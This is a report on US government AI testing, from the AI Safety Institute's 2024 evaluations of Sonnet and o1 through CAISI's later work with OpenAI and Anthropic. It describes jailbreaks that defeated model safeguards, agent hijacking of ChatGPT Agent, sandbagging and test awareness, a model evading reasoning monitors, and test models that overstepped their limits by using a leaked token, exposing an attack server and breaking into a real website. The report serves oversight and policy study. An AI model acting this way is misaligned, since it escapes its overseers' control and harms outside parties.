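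Sonnet did much worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. o1 matched the experts on tables and did worse on the other four parts. But it also matched them on cloning when US AISI asked it each question 20 times and took its most common answer.

These results depended heavily on how the tests were set up. For the sequence and cloning questions, US AISI let the models use ordinary bioinformatics software, which the human experts had also been able to use. The software clearly improved the models' scores on the sequence questions. Testing without it would have understated what the models could do for a real user.

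Multiple-choice questions may overstate a model's ability, because it can eliminate wrong answers without understanding the question. For the o1 report, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. o1 and most of the reference models generally did worse on these. Many of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 when the correct length was 379, so its lower scores somewhat understate its ability.

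It is hard to say how far these results bear on biological weapons. US AISI tested practical research skills, not knowledge about weapons, and was uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk. It thought better evidence would come from "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people carry out laboratory tasks.

UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings on either model. It may have had good reasons, since a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens could help people who intend harm. But outsiders cannot tell whether the British results were reassuring, and a public dataset of multiple-choice questions is less likely to settle the matter in biology than in any other field.

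### Software and AI development

The institutes also tested how well the models could write software and improve other AI systems. A model that is itself harmless might still help someone build a dangerous specialised one.

US AISI gave the models a set of machine-learning programs to improve, such as one that identifies marine wildlife in underwater photographs. A score of 0 per cent meant no improvement over a simple starting point, and 100 per cent generally meant matching the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57 per cent. The best reference model averaged 48 per cent according to the report's summary, but 46 per cent according to its detailed results. Even the larger gap was not statistically significant. o1 averaged 48 per cent, almost the same as the best reference model. The text describes nine tasks, but o1's average covers only the eight with published scores.

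The upgraded Sonnet was the new model in the first test and a reference model in the second, so the reports contain two sets of scores for it. On these machine-learning tasks, its score fell from 57 per cent to 49 per cent. The second test left out one of the nine tasks, but this doesn't explain the fall, since without that task Sonnet's first score would have been about 58 per cent. Between the tests, the testers raised the message limit from 60 to 100, but they also capped the total time that the model's programs could run at two hours. Sonnet solved 13 of the public hacking challenges in the first test and 14 in the second.

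So these scores measure a model together with the testers' software and rules. It is reasonable to compare two models within one report, but comparing Sonnet's 57 per cent with o1's 48 per cent would be a mistake because they come from different reports.

UK AISI's tests covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. Many of the tasks came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Sonnet outperformed the other models in its own test, though only narrowly in software engineering. o1 did noticeably worse than Sonnet in software engineering and about as well as o1-preview in general reasoning. The models nearly always failed the machine-learning tasks, which would take a human expert one to six hours. Sonnet succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts in its own test and o1 in 2 per cent.

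One group of tasks required the models to notice when a tool was giving wrong answers. o1 succeeded in only 24 per cent of attempts, while Sonnet and o1-preview each succeeded in over 70 per cent. It would be odd for o1 to be so much worse than its preview version at this, so the most likely cause is that the copy of o1 under test had general trouble with tools.

### Sonnet's safeguards

The institutes published safeguard results only for Sonnet. They sent it harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime, and tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The jailbreaks worked in most cases, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

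Sonnet's safeguards worked very well when no jailbreak was used, with 98 per cent of its answers to harmful requests scoring 1 on US AISI's 1-to-5 scale of helpfulness. With any of the four jailbreaks US AISI reported on, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Several of the jailbreaks that had worked on the June version of Sonnet still worked on the new one with little or no change. Both institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

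Another AI model did most of this scoring. US AISI checked this grader against 50 answers that staff had scored by hand. The grader gave the same score as the staff on 32 and was within one point on 47. That is good enough for a finding this large, though the staff had scored by intuition, without a written standard. The grader was an unreleased "helpful-only" version of Sonnet, which would not refuse to read harmful material. Anthropic therefore gave the institute at least some access to a model without the usual refusals, a kind of access that NIST did not mention when it announced the agreements.

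Weak safeguards are most dangerous on a model capable of serious harm. In the institutes' tests, Sonnet was still mediocre at hacking and mostly below expert level in biology. The institutes also did not test defences that a developer can use outside the model, such as monitoring for suspicious accounts. But the weak safeguards were a bad sign for later models, which would become more capable whether or not their safeguards improved.

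### Short access and an unfinished model

The institutes said they had little time for the tests. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. With more time, its staff would have tried other agent software and done more testing by hand. They had also spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person for the same work, so a user who spent more money or time might get better results.

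o1 presented an additional problem. The early version that OpenAI supplied often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests. This version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release.

All of these problems make a model look weaker than it is, so the scores are best read as a minimum. A high score is still good evidence that a model can do something. Low scores are the most reassuring results, but they may only show that the testers ran out of time.

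### No verdict on release

Both reports open with a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and said that judging the risk would require much more than these tests. They also warned against using the comparisons to decide which company's model was better.

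The disclaimer suited a body with no power over releases, and it stopped companies from advertising a test as government approval. It was also accurate, because the institutes had set no pass mark, so no score could have meant that a developer should wait. But readers could not learn from the 34 pages of results whether the government thought o1 was dangerous.

The companies' own documents do not fill this gap. OpenAI (2024) noted in one sentence of its o1 system card, published on the day of the model's release, that the institutes had tested "a version of" the model and that the card did not include the results. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint test but reports no findings. Anthropic decided under its Responsible Scaling Policy that Sonnet did not need the next level of safeguards, but did not say whether the institutes' success in getting round the existing ones affected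 that decision.

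## What changed when the institute became CAISI in June 2025?

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, a month after the institute published its report on o1. Over the next five months, he revoked the executive order behind much of its work, the institute's first director left, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new list of tasks. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force throughout.

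### The months before the renaming

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute lost no power of its own, and the Commerce Department did not close it. But developers no longer had to report large training runs and red-team results to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The government therefore lost a possible check on the voluntary tests, because officials could in principle have compared the required reports with what testers found.

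Elizabeth Kelly left the institute on 5 February. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters wrote that her departure made the young institute's direction uncertain. Within days, governments met in Paris for a successor to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", as Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that the administration left the institute's staff out of the summit.

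The same Axios story, from 19 February, also reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. The plan targeted probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, and an institute barely a year old presumably had many of them. Axios concluded that the cuts would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar number but said officials had not made a final decision.

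The actual cut was much smaller than the February forecast. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices, and none was technical staff. Still, two weeks of expecting dismissal can't have helped the institute keep or attract people whom AI companies also wanted to hire.

In March NIST also changed its agreement with the outside researchers who work with the institute. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expects of members and now asks them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article. NIST also removed the work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from. That work had been part of the institute's founding brief, so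 the new agreement was an early sign of what the administration wanted the institute to drop.

### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that "safety" covers harm in general, including harm from faulty design, while "security" usually implies an attacker. A chatbot giving a sick person dangerous medical advice is a safety problem, and a criminal using it to write malware is a security problem.

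The UK institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to work on subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's account slightly simplifies the history, because the institute's stated goal when Britain launched it in November 2023 was to explore all the risks, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

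Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, still told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, though the first kind fits awkwardly under "security". He called the institute critical to dealing with such risks. Lutnick's June 2025 statement contains nothing similar about American models.

### Lutnick's statement, clause by clause

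Days before the announcement, the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

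Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had no power to limit anyone, so the complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's AI policy in general. Lutnick then promised that commercial AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvão of Harvard's Kennedy School reasonably called the language "somewhat contradictory" (Carvão, 2025).

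CAISI's first listed role is to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Little changed for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had been dealing with the institute since 2024. Other companies might benefit from dealing with one office rather than several departments. But the role gave CAISI no power to require companies to contact it or other agencies to go through it.

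The Commerce Department then listed six tasks for CAISI. The first is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. The institute already had this task, but the guidelines are now about the security of AI systems, whereas the institute had also worked on safety.

CAISI's second task is to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but it probably means dangers that a tester can show today, such as a model breaking into a computer, rather than dangers that people only predict.

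Lutnick left out some of the dangers that Biden's order had named. He omitted radiological and nuclear weapons, perhaps because tests for them rely on secret information and CAISI was to lead only unclassified work. He also omitted a model's escape from human control. His words "such as" allow for that risk, but an official who wanted to stop work on it could argue that nobody had yet demonstrated it.

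The department also gave CAISI two new tasks. The first was to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. The second was to examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The department mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" by AI here, but only in adversaries' systems. An American model could also behave deceptively because someone tampered with it or its training went wrong.

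The institute already worked with other agencies before it became CAISI. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and elsewhere had helped to test o1. The new list of agencies to coordinate with includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It includes no health agency, but it isn't meant to be complete.

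The last task, representing American interests abroad, changed the most. CAISI was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Carvão pointed out in a commentary that the institute's 2024 strategy had called for global coordination on AI safety.

| Task | US AISI | CAISI | Change |
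|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements and model tests | Safety and security | "Demonstrable" risks to national security | Kept, narrower |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Safety, security and testing | Mainly security | Kept, narrower |
| Work with other agencies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| International work | Coordination on safety | Resisting foreign regulation, US dominance of standards | Redirected |
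| Main government contact for industry | No such title | Yes | Added |
| Adversaries' systems and AI competition | Not a founding task | Yes | Added |
| Identifying AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Discrimination and privacy | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |

A week later, Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, confirmed to the agency's advisory committee that the office would stay inside NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to make any of these changes.

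### What the AI Action Plan added

In July 2025 the White House published a national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which gives CAISI a part in sixteen recommendations. CAISI would work with developers to lead tests of frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This list restored the two kinds of weapon that Lutnick had left out. CAISI would also study adversaries' models, including whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

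Much of the rest was advice and security work for other parts of government:

- CAISI would help write guidelines so that federal agencies could test AI systems for themselves, and hold meetings on testing at least twice a year.
- It would help set technical standards for high-security data centres.
- Together with the defence and homeland security departments, it would help American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders.
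- It would advise agencies responding to AI failures and help the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure.
- It would help to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

One recommendation was closer to the institute's original purpose. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means working out why a model produces a particular output, control means keeping a model within limits even if it misbehaves, and robustness here means resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Most researchers would call this safety research. The White House justified the programme by noting that developers often cannot explain a model's output,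 as Kelly had also said in 2024, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described this research as central to the plan. That overstates its place, since it takes up one of thirty policy headings, and most of the others concern faster development, infrastructure and exports. Still, its inclusion shows that the administration had not ruled out work on models behaving unpredictably. The administration objected more clearly to other parts of Biden's agenda, and used the plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

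All of these were recommendations, and the plan came with no budget for CAISI. According to Transformer, the office had about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Sixteen assignments were a lot for an office of that size, even though other agencies would lead several of them.

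The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked progress on the plan's 103 recommendations. By late August 2026 the administration had produced a finished public result for seven and partly carried out 54. For another 33, the public record did not allow a judgement. CAISI had done fairly well at testing, with several published evaluations of Chinese models, including one done jointly with the British institute. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

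### The international network

The United States had helped found an international network of safety institutes in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Raimondo had announced plans for the network that May at the AI summit in Seoul, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

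Lutnick's instructions on foreign regulation seemed to threaten the network, because it included the European Union, whose AI law was the sort of regulation CAISI was supposed to resist. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that CAISI wanted "capture" rather than collaboration, but conceded that the old institute had also served American dominance.

The network continued, but it also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, with CAISI as host, and confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's participation as a way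 to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the office didn't get that name until June 2025.

The network's members continued to do technical work together. In February 2026 they published practices they agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they had not settled. They met again in Seoul that summer and completed their first full guidance document, for outside evaluators, on choosing tests, getting the best performance out of a model and making results comparable. It builds on NIST's guidance on automated testing, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States stayed in the network and shaped its methods, so the prediction of a break was wrong, at least up to the summer of 2026,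 though sharing test methods is a less ambitious goal than coordinating on safety.

### Continuity or a change of purpose?

People read the day's announcement in two quite different ways. Brad Carson, ARI's president, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (ARI). He said CAISI's work on model evaluation and security flaws was a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security go together. ARI wanted the administration to keep funding the office, so it may have been speaking diplomatically. Its release also credited Trump's first administration with starting NIST's work on frontier AI.

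A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) called the new name evidence of "a deeper change in national priorities". In their view, the old vision of AI governance was for the government to reduce long-term risks and answer to the public, while the new one puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

The wording supports Carvão and colleagues. The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name and mission. In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word from the name of the institute's partner consortium and redirected the consortium towards "AI innovation and adoption" to help carry out the Action Plan, according to The National (2026). The testing agreements that CAISI announced that month were about national security. When the office became CAISSI in autumn 2026, NIST kept Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, mostly replacing "AI" with "SI".

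The record on staff is more mixed. NIST spared its technical staff in the March 2025 dismissals, and Paul Christiano still held the title of head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer. But in April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall then took over. The removal shows how easily the White House could intervene in an office whose value depends on technical independence, though it is little evidence about the renaming itself.

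The tests provide the best evidence for Carson's view. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was testing frontier models and doing research as it always had. Its focus on hacking and biology was not new either, and neither 2024 report had included a test for discrimination or privacy. The phrase "demonstrable risks" mostly described what the testers were already doing. The subjects Lutnick dropped had appeared much more in the institute's guidance and research plans than in its work on unreleased models.

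Carson can therefore be right about the daily work and Carvão about its purpose. The purpose could still affect the work when two aims conflict. Suppose CAISI found an embarrassing flaw in a leading American model. Safety would give it a clear reason to warn the public once the developer had had time to fix the flaw, but because CAISI must also promote American dominance, it would have a reason to keep quiet. The new mission does not forbid a warning, but it makes one harder to defend inside the government.

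The institute had no legal powers before the renaming and gained none from it. Carson asked Congress to give CAISI enough "resources and authority", and Carvão wanted its mission written into law. A year later, Transformer noted that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government had any legal duty to listen to it.

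## What did later tests of American models find, and did the companies act on them?

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on CAISI's findings, though they did not have to. On 12 September each company published an account of weaknesses that government testers had found in its products, and of the repairs that followed. The American and British institutes had spent months trying to break the defences around the models, whereas their joint tests in 2024 had mostly measured what a model could do.

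### Two flaws in an agent product

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product in which a model operates a computer for the user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

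CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, because the product's other protections stood in the way. Its team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read and the agent follows them. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

A conventional security tester might have dismissed the software flaws as harmless, and someone who studied only the model might never have found them. CAISI had people with both kinds of expertise, so the case is good evidence that a government office can add to a company's own testing. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since the team apparently found the flaws in a product already in public use.

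### Months of attacks on safeguards

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met roughly once a week until after GPT-5 came out in August.

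UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, which are separate AI filters that look for harmful material. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI judged the safeguards much stronger by the end. Bypassing them all then took sophisticated techniques, and an attacker developing them would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

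Both institutes also tested the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They got harmful requests past the classifiers by disguising the requests or by giving the classifiers false information, and they built software that automatically improved its attacks. Anthropic patched several of these weaknesses. One universal jailbreak exposed a fault that a patch would not have fixed, so the company restructured its safeguards. This is the largest change that either company publicly attributed to government testers.

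Anthropic did not say which institute found what, which makes CAISI's work harder to judge. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also leaves the division unclear, attributing the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations "in partnership with" the British institute. According to OpenAI, UK AISI did the biological work, and CAISI's contribution was the work on ChatGPT Agent.

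The testers had far better access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some of their refusals removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, lists of known weaknesses, and live classifier scores, which show how close a failed attack came to working. UK AISI confirmed the depth of this access in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

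OpenAI pointed out that real attackers have none of these advantages and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. That is a fair point, but attackers can also spend as long as they want looking for them.

Both companies concluded that ongoing work finds more than a single test before launch does. Their experience supports this, because the testers often had to learn how a defence worked before they could beat it.

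### What the developers' reports say about CAISI

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, describes CAISI's part in the testing. CAISI received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests. Several other outside testers also examined the model.

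| Tester | Subject | Main result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Biology | No broad increase in dangerous ability over a GPT-5 without refusals |
| CAISI | Hacking | Better than earlier GPT models on set tasks, marginally better in experts' own trials |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks within five attempts (GPT-5.4: 71.4%) |
| UK AISI | Safeguards against hacking | One jailbreak worked on every harmful request tried |
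| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biology | Above all expert human scores on tests of knowledge |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios (GPT-5.4: 5) |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |

For the biology tests, CAISI worked with other government agencies on invented scenarios to test whether the model could help people who were already experts. The finding of "no broad increase" is mildly reassuring, but it does not rule out a narrow increase.

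CAISI's results are also the vaguest in the table, because OpenAI published no scores, task counts or test lengths for them. But OpenAI did give success rates, margins of error and computing limits for UK AISI's hacking tests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose their methods and resources. OpenAI's summary of CAISI's work falls well short of that, though secrecy about weapons may explain part of the gap.

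Five months later OpenAI released Astra, a much more dangerous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which means roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI cited outside tests of Astra's biological and hacking abilities by SecureBio and Irregular, and four private organisations tested its safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI named no government tester in those parts of the card, but CAISI may still have seen the model, because by then the government had stopped CAISI's public reports and was reviewing models in secret.

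Anthropic's reports are less specific about CAISI. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and thanks a number of external testers. Anthropic also lists CAISI, UK AISI and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. The list confirms that testing took place but doesn't show what CAISI learned.

CAISI also contributed to Anthropic's reports by helping UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan build a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can turn an agent against its user. Anthropic (2026) reported that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1 per cent against its successor, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0 per cent against the larger Opus 5.5. The benchmark gives developers a common way to measure progress, as one would hope from a standards laboratory. But CAISI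 may not have caused the improvement, because a company selling agents has its own reasons to make them hard to hijack.

There is less evidence about Google. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, despite promises to governments to publish such information. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named three private organisations, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

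Microsoft and xAI reached their agreements with CAISI only in May 2026. When NIST announced the agreements, it did not link any particular evaluation to either company's models, so it is unclear what CAISI has found in those models, if anything.

### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

Also in May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That total could include tests before release, tests after release and "other research", all of which NIST had just mentioned, so it is not a count of models or of models tested before release. If CAISI tested one model for both biology and hacking, it might have counted that as one evaluation or two.

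Most of the 40 or more evaluations seem to have no public results. No long report on an American model appears to have come out since the two in late 2024. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, and developers have summarised some of its other work, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.

A large number of completed tests is also weak evidence of their effect. Some may have found nothing to fix, and others may have only informed officials.

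### Which changes came from government tests?

The fix to ChatGPT Agent is the clearest American case of a company acting on test findings. CAISI found and reported flaws that were new to OpenAI, and OpenAI fixed them almost at once, so there is little doubt that the report prompted the fix. Anthropic's redesign is nearly as clear a case, because the company named the jailbreak that prompted it.

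The effect of UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is harder to isolate, because OpenAI was also running three other testing campaigns, totaling more than 5,000 hours, and working with several other partners. UK AISI's reports led to specific fixes, but another tester might have found some of the same weaknesses a little later.

Nearly all this evidence comes from organisations that wanted to show that the partnership was working. The companies chose which repairs to describe, and NIST was defending the value of a small office with an uncertain future. So the less flattering details are easier to believe, and the best of them concern GPT-5.5.

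UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. It worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration fault. The testers therefore could not confirm that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

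Other outside testers tried the final version, and it blocked every serious jailbreak they had confirmed in their own campaigns. That is somewhat reassuring, but they did not repeat the British attack. A rule requiring a successful retest would have delayed the launch, but no such rule applied.

No government test is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make generally available, offering it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic cited the model's large increase in capabilities and presented the decision as its own. Outside tests may have influenced it, but this is a guess. CAISI had little part in the export controls that blocked two Anthropic models that June.

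The lack of a public case in which a test delayed a release is only weak evidence that none did. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an unreleased model and the developer postponed the launch by two weeks to fix it, outsiders probably wouldn't know that the company had planned an earlier launch. The developer would have no reason to advertise the delay, and CAISI's agreements may well forbid disclosing it.

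Four dates for each model would do much to settle the matter: when the testers received it, when they reported, when the company had planned to launch it, and when it actually launched. Publishing these dates a year later would probably not help anyone build a weapon.

### Short access and early versions

Testing time was still short in 2026. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week, from 2 to 9 April, and tested two unfinished versions that differed slightly from the released model. SecureBio did not systematically check whether jailbreaks could get past the safeguards. CAISI's testing time is not public.

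UK AISI also limited GPT-5.5 to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on each attempt at a single hacking task, and to 100 million on simulated networks. The model was still improving when it reached those limits. On one simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean that the model could break into a well-guarded company. But a determined attacker could also make more than ten attempts.

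Outside testing before public release can also come too late to prevent an accident while a company's own staff are using the model. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after its staff had used a model widely for some time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI has since tightened its procedure. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI then restricted access for an initial period, but those tests were the company's own.

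Reviewers for the same index complained that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay some outside testers. CAISI is more independent in this respect because it is publicly funded. But it still depends on the developers for access to unreleased models, so it has some reason to be tactful if it wants to keep that access.

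### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it had detected the testing in 22.1 per cent of samples, compared with 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

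Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. In one experiment, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50 per cent on a set of questions, to see whether it would deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging). The model answered 99.6 per cent correctly, but it showed that it suspected a test in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none when there was no incentive. In some samples it identified the kind of test. The model may have been honest, or it may have worked out what the testers hoped to see.

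Anthropic found a similar trend in Claude Sonnet 5, which mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also appeared to differ between tests and real use. Anthropic said this awareness had so far changed the model's behaviour only modestly, but that the trend deserved close attention.

For a body like CAISI, which mainly measures dangerous abilities, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is a larger worry than test recognition, because a model that recognises a hacking test but still tries its best gives a valid score. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. It also concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's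 reasoning. The finding does not show that Astra cheated in any outside test, but it does make a low score from such a model weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

### Test models that reached the internet

In July 2026 OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of two external hacking tests. CAISI ran neither test, but both were run with some of the usual safeguards turned down or off, as any test of dangerous abilities needs to be. OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August.

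The first incident happened at UK AISI, where staff had asked models to break into three connected imitation networks. They had given the models internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions specified which networks the models could attack, but not how they could use the wider internet. UK AISI later found 19 occasions when models had gone beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

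GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The server set-up failed, and there is no evidence that it affected anybody. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

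The second incident did affect an outsider. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. One model, apparently treating the real website as part of the exercise, broke in through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular paused the tests, notified those affected and found no damage beyond the site's own data.

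UK AISI's accident happened because it allowed internet access but left the rules incomplete, and Irregular's happened because it failed to isolate its test. Neither accident required the model to escape from a secure enclosure. But a weaker model would have done less with the same opportunity, and testers can no longer rely on a model's incompetence to limit the effects of their mistakes.

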